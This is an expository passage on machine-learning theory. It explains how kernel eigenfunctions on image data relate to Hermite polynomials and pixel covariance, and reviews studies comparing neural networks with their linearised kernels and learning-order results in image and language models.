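The error formula predicts how many examples a kernel needs, but Canatar and colleagues had to compute the eigenfunctions numerically, which shows little about what kind of functions they are. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues proposed an explicit formula for them in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (2025). For many kernels, the eigenfunctions on photographs are close to simple polynomials, and the covariance of the pixels largely determines how they rank by eigenvalue. This allows a test of claim 2, that the top eigenfunctions are low-frequency, because neither the degree of a polynomial nor the variance of the pixels depends on the kernel.

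### Principal components

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 across a set of photographs and their covariance, the average product of the two values after subtracting each pixel's mean, is 0.9. Then the sum of the two pixels divided by √2 has a variance of 1.9, their difference divided by √2 has a variance of 0.1, and the sum and difference are uncorrelated.

They are the principal components of this small dataset. In general, principal components are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, ordered by variance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. The directions uᵢ are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances γᵢ are its eigenvalues, which are different from the kernel's eigenvalues λ. Dividing each component by its standard deviation gives a coordinate with variance 1:

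zᵢ = (uᵢ · x)/√γᵢ

### The one-dimensional case

The formula applies to rotation-invariant kernels, whose value depends only on the lengths of two inputs and their inner product. They include the Gaussian kernel and the infinite-width kernels of fully connected networks. For inputs of a fixed length, such a kernel is a power series in the inner product:

K(x, x′) = c₀ + c₁(x · x′) + (c₂/2)(x · x′)² + (c₃/6)(x · x′)³ + …

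Suppose each input is a single number x drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance γ, and each term of the series is much smaller than the one before. Applying the kernel to a function f then means multiplying f(x′) by K(x, x′) and averaging over x′.

For the constant function 1, the average is c₀ plus much smaller terms, so λ is about c₀. For the function x, the c₀ term averages to zero, and the next term gives c₁x times the average of x′², which is c₁γx, so λ is about c₁γ.

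The function x² needs a correction, because its average is γ and eigenfunctions must be perpendicular to the constant. Subtracting the average gives x² − γ. The c₀ and c₁ terms now contribute nothing, and the c₂ term gives

(c₂/2) x² × average of x′²(x′² − γ) = (c₂/2) x² × (3γ² − γ²) = c₂γ²x².

This is c₂γ² times x² − γ, plus a small constant. A slight change to the constant part of the eigenfunction cancels this constant, as long as c₂γ² is much smaller than c₀. The eigenvalue is therefore about c₂γ².

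Repeating the procedure for higher powers produces the Hermite polynomials. With z = x/√γ, the first four are 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2 and (z³ − 3z)/√6. The polynomial of degree ℓ has an eigenvalue of about c_ℓ γ^ℓ and crosses zero ℓ times, so higher-degree polynomials oscillate more. If x were instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the same steps would give the Legendre polynomials.

### Several directions at once

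With many principal components, the eigenfunctions are products of one Hermite polynomial per component. If αᵢ is the degree in component i and |α| is the total degree, the formula is

λ_α = c_|α| ∏ᵢ γᵢ^αᵢ.

This example uses two components with variances 1 and 0.05, and a kernel with c₁ = 0.1, c₂ = 0.01 and c₃ = 0.001. The table's last column gives the root-mean-square slope, which measures how quickly the function's output changes as the input moves through pixel space.

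| Function | Eigenvalue | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the strong direction | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Quadratic in the strong direction | 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 | 1.4 |
| Linear in the weak direction | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 4.5 |
| Cubic in the strong direction | 0.001 × 1³ = 0.001 | 1.7 |
| Product of the two directions | 0.01 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | 4.6 |
| Quadratic in the weak direction | 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025 | 6.3 |

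The quadratic function of the strong direction has a larger eigenvalue than the linear function of the weak one, so gradient descent with this kernel learns the quadratic in half the time. Degree alone would give the opposite order. The result is less odd than it looks because the inputs hardly vary in the weak direction, so a linear function has to be steep there to produce outputs of ordinary size.

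However, a less steep function does not always have a larger eigenvalue. The cubic is much less steep than the linear function of the weak direction, but its eigenvalue is smaller. The formula therefore supports claim 2 only with a qualification. The top eigenfunctions have a low degree and depend on directions in which the data vary a lot, so they usually vary slowly with the input. If all directions had the same variance, only the degree would matter, as it does for spherical harmonics.

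### Coarse patterns in photographs

In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so their sum varies much more than their difference. If the covariance of two pixels depended only on their relative position, the principal components would be waves across the picture, for the same reason that the eigenfunctions on a circle are waves. Waves of higher image frequency would have lower variance. Real photographs only roughly meet this condition, since skies tend to be at the top and objects in the middle. But their strongest components are still coarse patterns, such as overall brightness or a gradual change from top to bottom, and their weakest are fine textures.

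The covariance of the pixels links image frequency to function frequency. A rotation-invariant kernel does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so the preference for coarse patterns comes from the photographs.

The two examples from the introduction both have small eigenvalues, but for different reasons. The checkerboard function is linear in the pixels, but photographs hardly vary in the checkerboard direction, so γ is tiny. The sine of a thousand times the average brightness depends on a direction in which photographs vary a lot, but approximating it takes polynomials of very high degree. For a kernel of this kind, the easy functions of a photograph are low-degree polynomials of its coarse brightness and colour patterns.

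### Predicting learning curves

Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limits: a very wide Gaussian kernel, and a power series whose coefficients shrink very quickly. For photographs the formula is an assumption that has to be checked. They computed large kernel matrices and compared the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions with the formula. The match was close for a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m, a set of more than five million artificial images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. It was also close for a Laplace kernel on SVHN's images of house numbers, and for the NTK of a ReLU network on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

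They then put the formula's eigenvalues into the known error formula for kernel regression, which also requires the target's power on each Hermite polynomial. They estimated that power from 80,000 labelled images. Because photographs are not exactly Gaussian, the polynomials overlap slightly, and a simple estimate counts some of the power more than once. They removed the overlap by subtracting from each polynomial the part that earlier ones covered.

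The real tasks included telling vehicles from animals in CIFAR-5m and even from odd digits in SVHN. For ImageNet, the targets were artificial polynomials of the principal components, and the predicted quantity was the number of examples the kernel needed to bring the squared error down to 0.5. The predictions agreed well with the measured errors. Predicted curves that treated the images as equally variable in every direction were clearly wrong, so accurate predictions need the covariance.

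This is the best evidence so far that claim 2 holds for kernels on photographs. It also supports claim 4, since the same polynomials predict the test error. But despite the paper's title, the covariance alone does not predict the error on a real task. These predictions, like the earlier ones, also require the labels' alignment as an input.

### Where the formula fails

Karkada and colleagues identify three conditions for the formula to work. One is that the coefficients fall quickly enough that each degree has much smaller eigenvalues than the one before. For a Gaussian kernel, each coefficient is the previous one divided by the square of the kernel's width, so a narrow kernel violates this condition. In a test with a largest variance of 0.83, the formula failed once the width fell to about 1. A two-layer network without bias terms also violates the condition, because c₃ is zero and c₄ is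 not. This is the same gap at odd frequencies that Basri and colleagues found on the circle.

For kernels with a kink, such as the Laplace kernel and the NTK of rectified linear units, the inputs must also have similar lengths. This happens when the variance is spread over many directions, which the effective dimension measures:

(Σᵢ γᵢ)² / Σᵢ γᵢ²

Ten equal variances give an effective dimension of 10, while the variances 1 and 0.05 give 1.1. The formula usually works when the effective dimension is at least about 20. Unprocessed CIFAR-5m images have 3,072 pixel values but an effective dimension of only about 9, because a few coarse patterns account for most of the variance. The formula still works on them for the smooth Gaussian kernel. For the Laplace kernel and the NTK, the researchers partly evened out the variances and scaled every image to length one, which raised the effective dimension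 to about 21 on SVHN and 40 on ImageNet. They also gave the NTK large bias terms to make its coefficients fall quickly. The evidence is therefore weakest for the NTK, the kernel that matters most here, because the researchers adjusted both the images and the kernel's settings to suit the formula.

The remaining condition is that the data must be "Gaussian enough", which has no precise definition. The leading principal components of CIFAR-10 have roughly bell-shaped distributions. The distributions are less bell-shaped for SVHN, less still for MNIST, and not at all bell-shaped for a table of mushroom characteristics. The formula's accuracy fell in the same order, although the general trend remained visible even for the mushrooms. The theory therefore describes MNIST less accurately than CIFAR-10, even though a kernel learns MNIST more easily.

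The formula also doesn't cover convolutional networks, whose kernels are not rotation-invariant. Xiao's results on patches showed that covariance and degree are not enough to predict which functions are easy for these networks.

### Training time in networks that learn features

Claim 3 is that practical networks follow the kernel. To test whether the order holds when the kernel changes during training, Karkada and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, scaled so that they learned features. Each network's target was a single Hermite polynomial, computed from Gaussian inputs or CIFAR-5m images, and they stopped training when the squared error reached 0.1.

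The eigenvalue predicted the training time well, but the time was proportional to λ^(−1/2), whereas the decay formula gives λ^(−1). If one polynomial's eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller than another's, a network with a fixed kernel takes 10,000 times as long to learn it, but these networks took only about 100 times as long. The exponent stayed near −1/2 when the researchers changed the width, depth, learning rate, batch size or spread of variances. It was −1 when they rescaled the network so that its kernel hardly changed during training. With extremely strong feature learning it was about −0.4, which the researchers expect to depend on the settings.

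In these experiments, the initial kernel predicted the order of learning but greatly overestimated the differences in learning time. Each network had to learn only one polynomial, whereas a real target combines many, and learning one may change how quickly the network learns the next.

### Means first, then covariances

Other research finds a similar learning order without using kernels. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that networks first learn an essentially linear classifier. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) described the order in terms of the data instead of the function. It proposed that a network first tells classes apart by their means, then by their covariances, and only later by higher-order statistics. These describe patterns among three or more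 pixels that the means and covariances do not capture, and which are absent from a Gaussian distribution.

They worked this out for a perceptron, a single unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an S-shaped function. Its weights first point along the difference between the class means, then turn towards the linear discriminant, which gives less weight to features that vary a lot within each class. Suppose the class means differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated features, whose variances within each class are 4 and 1. The difference between the means weights the features equally, while the discriminant gives the first a quarter of the weight of the second. Later, fourth-order statistics turn the weights further towards the best possible boundary.

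To study deeper networks, Refinetti and colleagues made artificial versions of CIFAR-10. In the simplest version, they drew the images of each class from a Gaussian with that class's mean and covariance. Two other versions came from generative models and also reproduced some higher-order statistics, which CIFAR-5m matched more accurately than the other did. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version from the same starting weights and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images.

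For about 50 steps, or about an eighth of one pass through the data, the network trained on the Gaussian images was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs. The match lasted about 1,000 steps for the weaker generative model and 2,000 for CIFAR-5m. Other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, gave similar results. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet did too, though it learned faster, so the learning order does not depend on starting from random weights.

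But equal accuracy does not prove that two networks use the same information. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this more directly by training networks on real images and changing the test images. In one test, they shifted and stretched the images of one class until their mean and covariance matched those of another class, while changing each image as little as possible. If a network relies only on these statistics, it should assign the edited images to the new class. The share of edited images that a modern convolutional network assigned to the new class peaked above 40% after 1,024 of 65,536 training steps. A network that still recognised the original objects would choose the new class less often than the 10% expected from random guessing.

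Another test removed the higher-order statistics by drawing random images that matched each class's means and covariances but had as little other structure as possible. People can't recognise the classes in the CIFAR-10 versions, but the networks classified many of them correctly early in training. Accuracy peaked later and higher on these images than on images that matched only the statistics of individual pixels. By the end of training, accuracy on the artificial images had often fallen below chance. It declined little for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, probably because means and covariances alone are enough to produce recognisable digits and clothes.

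These results also bear on claim 1. If a network can classify photographs better than chance from means and covariances, the labels must have some power on low-degree functions of the pixels. Some of the reasons are mundane, such as background color. When Refinetti and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two groups, they put birds with ships because both usually appear against a blue background.

### Short word sequences in language models

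Language models predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The low-order statistics of text are n-gram frequencies, which count how often a sequence of n tokens occurs. Belrose and colleagues proved that these frequencies are moments in the same sense as the means and covariances of pixels. For example, suppose one variable is 1 when the first token is "the" and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when the second token is "dog" and 0 otherwise. The average of their product is the frequency of "the dog".

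They tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or of token pairs. The loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between about 64 and 256 training steps, earlier for the single-token text, and then rose until about step 1,024. In the larger models it later fell again, apparently because they had learned to pick up the statistics of unfamiliar text from the context.

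*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports the same progression in more than 1,400 saved versions of models with three architectures. The models' word probabilities matched single-word frequencies most closely at first, then the frequencies of pairs, and so on up to sequences of five words. Word frequencies, n-gram probabilities and a measure of how similar a word's meaning is to its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

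In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) created versions of a Wikipedia text collection that kept interactions among only a limited number of tokens, which, unlike the words in an n-gram, didn't have to be adjacent. They trained a small transformer on the real text and measured its loss on each version. The losses were close for about the first 20 epochs. After about 60 epochs, the loss stopped improving on versions with only low-order interactions but continued to fall on those with higher-order ones.

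These studies support the claimed order in which models learn statistics, but they do not test the kernel explanation because none of them computed the eigenfunctions of a language model's kernel.

### Are the two orders the same?

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing for more research on training, notes that the two accounts "are not straightforward generalizations of each other". One concerns the frequencies of the learned function, and the other the moments of the data. The paper leaves open whether a single theory could cover both. It raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur unusually often, and that such patterns in nature tend to be low-order and low-frequency.

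A kernel with Hermite eigenfunctions that learns low-degree polynomials first must also use low-order statistics first. With two equally large classes labelled +1 and −1, the target's component along an eigenfunction is the average of the label times the eigenfunction, which equals half the difference between the eigenfunction's averages in the two classes. For a linear eigenfunction, this is half the difference between the class means in one direction. For a quadratic one, it depends on the differences between the classes' average squares and products, which the means and covariances determine. Eigenfunctions of higher degree also depend on higher-order statistics.

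The match is not exact, because the kernel's order also depends on the variances. In the example with two directions, the kernel learns a difference in the classes' variance along the strong direction before a difference in their means along the weak one, whereas a strict order of statistics would put all the means first. The image experiments cannot distinguish between these predictions, because they matched or edited the statistics in all directions at once. A suitable test would change the means only in weak directions and the covariances only in strong ones.

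The kernel's order could also explain a result that puzzled Refinetti and colleagues. Their artificial datasets almost certainly differed from CIFAR-10 in their third-order statistics, yet networks trained on them kept pace with networks trained on CIFAR-10 long after matching the covariances alone had stopped being enough. The team suspected that only some of the higher-order statistics mattered at that stage. In the Hermite formula, degree-3 polynomials have sizeable eigenvalues only in the strongest directions, so errors in the other directions would have little effect at first.

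The drop in accuracy on artificial images late in training is also compatible with both accounts. The network may have retained what it learned about the means and covariances while adding higher-degree terms that help on real photographs but reduce accuracy on images without the usual higher-order structure.

The accounts do differ when a network uses higher-order statistics in a way that a fixed kernel cannot. For example, a perceptron whose weights start near zero has an initial kernel proportional to x · x′, so regression with that kernel can only fit a linear function by least squares, which depends on just the means and covariances. The perceptron's boundary also stays a straight line throughout training, but its position comes to depend on fourth-order statistics.

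The difference between networks and fixed kernels can be large in high dimensions. In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) trained networks to separate two classes that differed only in their higher-order statistics along a single direction. The networks succeeded with a number of examples proportional to d², where d is the dimension. With the same amount of data, random features, a method that works like a fixed kernel, did no better than guessing. To cover degree 4, a rotation-invariant kernel has to learn about d⁴/24 separate polynomials. In 100 dimensions that is roughly 4 million, compared with 10,000 for d². *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) found that networks learn higher-order statistics faster when the relevant directions are correlated with those they have already found from means and covariances. The order is the same as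 before, but the early stages help with the later ones, whereas a fixed kernel learns each eigenfunction separately.

The most direct evidence that the two orders can coincide in a network that learns features comes from a different task. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) gave models example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) from a hidden linear rule and had them predict y for a new x. The training data contained a limited set of rules. With a fixed kernel, the model first learns to apply the average rule. It then learns a degree-3 polynomial that estimates the rule from the examples, which also works on new rules. Finally, it learns higher-degree polynomials, which depend on higher-order statistics of the training rules and shift its predictions towards rules it has memorised. The error on new rules therefore falls and then rises, even though the kernel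 never changes.

If transformers follow the same order, removing a higher-order statistic from the training rules should delay memorisation. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 rules that differed mainly in their fourth-order statistics. With an ordinary set, a transformer first came close to the general solution and then began to memorise. Reducing the fourth-order statistic to 0.3 of its usual size delayed memorisation, and removing it kept the transformer doing well on new rules throughout training. The number of rules was the same in every case, so it cannot explain the difference. But the inputs were Gaussian and the rules linear, and nobody has yet made a comparable prediction for a transformer trained on ordinary text.

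## Networks trained on the eigenfunctions of their own kernel

If practical networks follow their initial kernel, as claim 3 says, they should learn the kernel's top eigenfunctions most easily and the others in order of eigenvalue. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested this on CIFAR-10 images. They compared each network with its linearised version, the first-order approximation around the starting weights w₀:

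f_lin(w; x) = f(w₀; x) + ∇f(w₀; x) · (w − w₀)

The linearised version has as many weights as the network, but its kernel never changes. Any large difference between the two therefore suggests that the initial kernel does not fully describe the network's training.

### Labels made from the kernel

The researchers computed the empirical kernel for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and ordered its eigenvectors by eigenvalue. For task j, they labelled each image +1 or −1 by the sign of the j-th eigenvector's entry for that image. Only the labels differ between tasks.

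The experiments used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units, a small convolutional network called LeNet, and a ResNet-18. Each trained for 100 epochs by stochastic gradient descent with momentum. For the ResNet-18, computing the kernel matrix alone took up to 32 hours on four graphics processors.

Accuracy on held-out images fell steadily as the eigenfunction's index rose, for both the networks and their linearised versions. The networks also took longer to reach a training loss of 0.01 on later eigenfunctions, and their weights moved further. A fixed kernel would give the same pattern, since the training time and the squared distance the weights move are both inversely proportional to the eigenvalue. The paper plots the results for the first 1,000 eigenfunctions as curves, and the table gives the approximate range of each graph's axes.

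| Network | Accuracy, network and linearised version | Epochs to a training loss of 0.01 | Distance moved by the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 70–100% | 0–75 | 20–40 |
| LeNet | 80–100% | 0–40 | 0–7.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 60–100% | 0–30 | 0–60 |

The linearised versions were much more accurate than the networks themselves. On the 400th eigenfunction, the linearised ResNet-18 classified 92.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 64.7% for the ResNet-18 itself. Training with Adam instead gave the same pattern. On MNIST digits, accuracy again fell with the index, but the curves for LeNet and its linearised version crossed near the 500th eigenfunction, so which one was more accurate depended on the eigenfunction.

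The linearised version has an advantage here because its own kernel supplied the labels. The comparison is also imperfect because the ResNet-18 used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, while its linearised version kept the normalisation settings frozen. Each eigenfunction experiment also used only one random start, because the kernels took so much computation.

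Taking the sign also changes the target. According to the paper's supplement, the correlation between an eigenvector and its signs is about 0.78. Squaring this puts about 61% of the label power on the intended eigenvector and the other 39% on other eigenvectors. The steady fall in accuracy suggests that the intended eigenvector still largely determines how difficult each task is.

### The alignment measure

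To compare tasks that are not eigenfunctions, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use a single number. For a target f and a kernel K, the alignment is the average of f(x) K(x, x′) f(x′) over all pairs of inputs:

α(f) = E[f(x) K(x, x′) f(x′)] = Σⱼ λⱼ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the target's power on the j-th eigenfunction. On a finite dataset, α(f) is yᵀKy/n², which is large when images of the same class have high kernel similarity. If the target is a single eigenfunction, α(f) is its eigenvalue.

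Generalisation bounds for kernels depend on a different quantity, the squared kernel norm Σⱼ pⱼ/λⱼ. It is hard to estimate because the smallest eigenvalues contribute most to it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two:

(Σⱼ pⱼ)² ≤ (Σⱼ λⱼ pⱼ) × (Σⱼ pⱼ/λⱼ)

For labels of ±1, the powers add up to 1, so the squared norm is at least 1/α(f). The researchers conclude that high alignment is a good proxy for a small norm. The inequality is only a lower bound, though, so it proves that a badly aligned target has a large norm but not that a well-aligned target has a small one. The table shows two targets that the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

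| Target | α(f) | Lower limit on squared norm | Actual squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All power on an eigenvalue of 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% on an eigenvalue of 1, 1% on an eigenvalue of 0.0001 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 101 |

The second target has ten times the alignment and ten times the squared norm of the first. The limit is exact when the target is a single eigenfunction, so the proxy works perfectly on those tasks. It is less reliable for real labels, whose power is spread over many eigenvalues.

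For the NTK, the alignment has a simpler form. Since K(x, x′) is the inner product of two gradients, the average over pairs separates into

α(f) = ‖E[f(x) ∇f(w₀; x)]‖²,

where ∇f(w₀; x) is the gradient of the network's output, not of the target. One can compute this from a single average over the images, without a kernel matrix. It also has a direct meaning for training. If the initial outputs are zero and the loss is half the mean squared error, the average inside the bars is the direction of steepest descent, and α(f) is the rate at which the loss first falls. In the table's second target, gradient descent removes 99% of the error quickly and then takes a very long time over the last 1%. The alignment measures the fast start, while the norm also reflects the slow finish.

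### Linear tasks along easy and hard directions

The second set of tasks comes from *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020). Each artificial image in these tasks is

x = εyv + noise,

where y is the label, +1 or −1, v is a direction in pixel space, ε sets the strength of the signal, and the noise is perpendicular to v. Only the component along v distinguishes the classes, so a flat boundary separates them perfectly. With 10,000 training images, several well-known convolutional networks fitted the training labels almost perfectly but generalised for only some directions. Simple logistic regression, which fits a flat boundary directly, did better.

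A major cause is pooling, in which a layer replaces neighbouring values with a single summary value. Averaging neighbouring pairs turns the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) into zeros, so later layers receive no signal in that direction. When the researchers removed the pooling layers, the networks performed about equally well in all the tested directions, and their test accuracy improved even though they had more capacity to overfit.

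The neural anisotropy directions of a network are perpendicular directions in pixel space, ordered from easiest to hardest to learn. The 2021 paper derives them from the kernel. For standard Gaussian inputs and a linear target f(x) = u · x, the alignment equals the squared length of the average rate at which the network's gradient changes as the input moves along u. The proof uses Stein's lemma, by which the average of h(x)(u · x) over Gaussian inputs equals the average slope of h along u.

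For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + 0.001w₂x₂. Its gradient with respect to the weights is (x₁, 0.001x₂), so the alignment is 1 for the target x₁ and 0.000001 for the target x₂. The model can represent both targets, but learning x₂ requires a weight 1,000 times as large. The alignments of the linear tasks also span roughly six orders of magnitude for LeNet and ResNet-18.

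These tasks count against claim 2 for convolutional networks. In the 2021 experiments, ε and the standard deviation of the noise were both 1, so the data varied equally in every direction and every target u · x had the same slope. The targets therefore all have the same function frequency, and a rotation-invariant kernel would give them the same alignment. The order of the directions does not simply follow image frequency either, since in some networks, such as DenseNet-121, they do not go steadily from low to high image frequency.

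Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained LeNet and ResNet-18 on linear tasks along the directions they had calculated. Both the networks and their linearised versions were more accurate on directions with higher alignment. This time the networks were much more accurate than the linearised versions, even though the directions came from the linearised model. One likely reason is that a network can amplify a weak direction as it trains, whereas a fixed kernel gives it the same small weight throughout.

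### Reversing the directions of real images

The 2020 paper also tested whether the directions matter for real photographs. The researchers expressed each CIFAR-10 training and test image as a combination of a network's directions, then reversed the order of the coefficients, so that the content along the easiest direction moved to the hardest. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was much lower.

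Reversing the coefficients preserves the distance between every pair of images, so nearby images are as likely to have similar labels as before, and a rotation-invariant kernel would perform exactly as well. The fall in accuracy must therefore come from a worse match between the images and the architecture. This is good evidence that "similar inputs have similar labels" is not a full explanation, at least when similarity means distance between pixel values.

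In another experiment, the researchers added a faint artificial signal to the training images that revealed the class. A ResNet-18 relied on the signal and did badly on ordinary test images when the signal lay along an easy direction, but it learned the photographs almost as well as usual when the signal lay along one of the hardest. They suggest that training finds the solution that uses the easiest directions available.

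Such effects also occur for curved boundaries. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) used a nonlinear task that lay in a single plane of a high-dimensional space. The plane's orientation affected whether a ResNet generalised, but not whether fully connected networks did.

### Where each model does better

The remaining task uses real labels from CIFAR-10, with Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues labelling the first five classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) +1 and the other five −1. The networks did better than their linearised versions, mostly when the training set was larger. With fewer images, a network can fit the labels while staying close to its starting weights, where the linear approximation is accurate.

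| Tasks | Same order of difficulty? | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of kernel eigenfunctions, CIFAR-10 images | Yes | Linearised version |
| Linear targets, artificial images | Yes | Network |
| Five classes against five, CIFAR-10 images | Only one task | Network, mainly with many images |

### The kernel turns towards the labels

The paper attributes both the advantage and the disadvantage to changes in the kernel. The researchers measured how concentrated the binary CIFAR task's labels were on the kernel's first 50 eigenvectors before and after 200 epochs of training.

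| Network | Concentration before training | Concentration after training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 26.0% | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| LeNet | 25.8% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 22.7% | 96.7% | 81.4% |

The ResNet-18 started with the lowest concentration and ended with the highest accuracy. This suggests that initial concentration is not a reliable way to choose between architectures, though three networks are too few to prove much. Final concentration ranks the networks in the same order as accuracy, but it is measured on training labels that each network has already learned to fit, so it cannot by itself show why the network generalises.

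After LeNet trained on the 500th eigenfunction, the kernel's alignment with that eigenfunction had risen far more than its alignment with any other. The other alignments also grew because the network's gradients became larger, but their relative sizes hardly changed. Training on other eigenfunctions produced the same pattern. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why the kernel moves towards the labels.

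To see what the change does, they linearised the ResNet-18 again after training it on the 400th eigenfunction. This gave a kernel method that used the network's final kernel instead of its initial one.

| Model | Speed of fitting the training labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised with the initial kernel | Slow | 92.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Fast | 64.7% |
| Linearised with the final kernel | Fast | 57.8% |

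The two linearised models differ only in their kernels, so the new kernel must cause both the faster fit and the loss of accuracy. For all three architectures, kernels taken after a few epochs of training on this task already generalised much worse. On the binary CIFAR task, by contrast, the change in the kernel greatly improved the test accuracy of some models.

A simplified model shows how the same change can help or hurt. Suppose training adds one term to the kernel:

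K_new(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + c g(x)g(x′)

Here g is a function that matches the labels on the training images, and c is a large number. The labels lie along a direction with a very large eigenvalue, so the new kernel fits them almost at once. Its predictions on other images are close to g(x), because g has a very small norm under the new kernel, so its test accuracy is roughly that of g. The new kernel is better than the old one if g reflects patterns that hold for new images and worse if g reflects coincidences in the training set, even though its measured alignment with the training labels is equally high in both cases.

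The paper's explanation is that the change hurts when a task does not suit the network's own tendencies. This is plausible, but it gives no way to tell in advance which tasks will suit a network, and the paper leaves that question open. High alignment between the final kernel and the training labels can also accompany poor generalisation, which limits claim 4.

### Fully connected networks on ordinary images

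A kernel can also beat a network on labels that did not come from the kernel. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) trained s × [f(w; x) − f(w₀; x)] and used the fixed multiplier s to control how much the kernel changed. If s is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the labels and the kernel barely changes, which is called lazy training. If s is small, the weights have to move further and the network learns features.

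The boundary between lazy training and feature learning lay at a multiplier inversely proportional to the square root of the layer width. Fully connected networks generally had a lower test error with lazy training, but convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better when they learned features.

Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*. When a fully connected network learns features, its hidden units gather into a limited number of distinct directions, so its output is a sum of relatively few sharp bends. Lazy training keeps the units spread out, which gives a smoother function.

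For a very smooth target on a sphere in d dimensions, their theory predicts that the error of a two-layer network falls as n^(−2d/(d−1)) with the NTK and as n^(−(d+2)/(d−1)) with feature learning, where n is the number of examples. In five dimensions, cutting the error tenfold takes about 2.5 times as many examples with the NTK and 3.7 times as many with feature learning. The rates are equal if the sphere is a circle or the target is sufficiently rough. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but numerical tests supported the predictions.

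On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Petrini and colleagues measured how much a network's output changed when they slightly warped an image, relative to when they added random noise of the same size. Warping hardly ever changes what a picture shows, so a good classifier should be insensitive to it. The lazily trained networks were less sensitive to warping by this measure and had lower test error. This supports the idea that smoothness helps on photographs, but the evidence is a correlation. The relevant smoothness is also along particular changes to the image, not in every direction.

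These findings seem to conflict with the result on the binary CIFAR task, where the fully connected network beat its linearised version. Width may explain the difference. That network had only 100 units per layer, and Geiger and colleagues note that random variation in the initial kernel makes narrow networks less accurate. Their comparisons included much wider networks, whose kernels vary less.

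### Ranking tasks and predicting errors

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that alignment with the initial kernel can rank tasks by difficulty for real networks. Their experiments support this within each set of tasks, but the order can reverse when tasks from different sets are compared. The ResNet-18 scored 81.4% on the binary CIFAR task and 64.7% on the 400th eigenfunction. The CIFAR task was harder for its linearised version, which scored 92.8% on the eigenfunction but less than the network's 81.4% on the CIFAR task.

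The original proposal is about why real labels are easier to learn than other possible labels for the same images, but here the initial kernel wrongly predicts which of the two tasks is easier when only one of them has real labels.

Even when the kernel ranks tasks correctly by difficulty, it can be wrong about the size of the network's error. On the 400th eigenfunction, the linearised version misclassified 7.2% of the test images and the network 35.3%. On other tasks, the linearised version does worse than the network. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a review of current theory, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that predictions based on linearised networks often overestimate how many examples a network needs. No single correction can therefore convert the kernel's errors into the network's across all tasks.

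Predicting the error correctly is much stronger evidence than predicting only the order, because any quantity that falls steadily with the eigenfunction index would give the right order, but few theories would produce the right errors by accident. The kernel formula predicted the error correctly for some fully connected networks on two-class image tasks. Predictions from the initial kernel were wrong for the ResNet-18 on the 400th eigenfunction, and on the binary CIFAR task they underestimated what networks can learn from a large set of photographs.

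The fixed-kernel description may work better when training starts from a network that has already learned something similar. That network's kernel is already well aligned with targets like the one it was trained on, so a related task should require only small changes to the weights. The 2026 review cites evidence that fine-tuning language models (training them further on a narrower task) is close to linear. But the kernel in this case, as with the pretrained ResNets, comes from the earlier training.

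## How the kernel changes during training

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw each network's kernel turn towards the labels during training. The smallest network in which this can happen has one hidden unit without a rectifier:

f(x) = a(w · x)

Training adjusts the number a and the vector w. The derivative of the output with respect to a is w · x, and the gradient with respect to w is ax, so the kernel is

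K(x, x′) = a²(x · x′) + (w · x)(w · x′).

The first term weights all input directions equally, while the second depends on the direction of w. When the network fits the training labels, a(w · xᵢ) equals yᵢ, so the second term becomes yᵢyⱼ/a². This term adds ‖y‖²/a² to the kernel's strength along the label vector y and nothing along patterns perpendicular to y.
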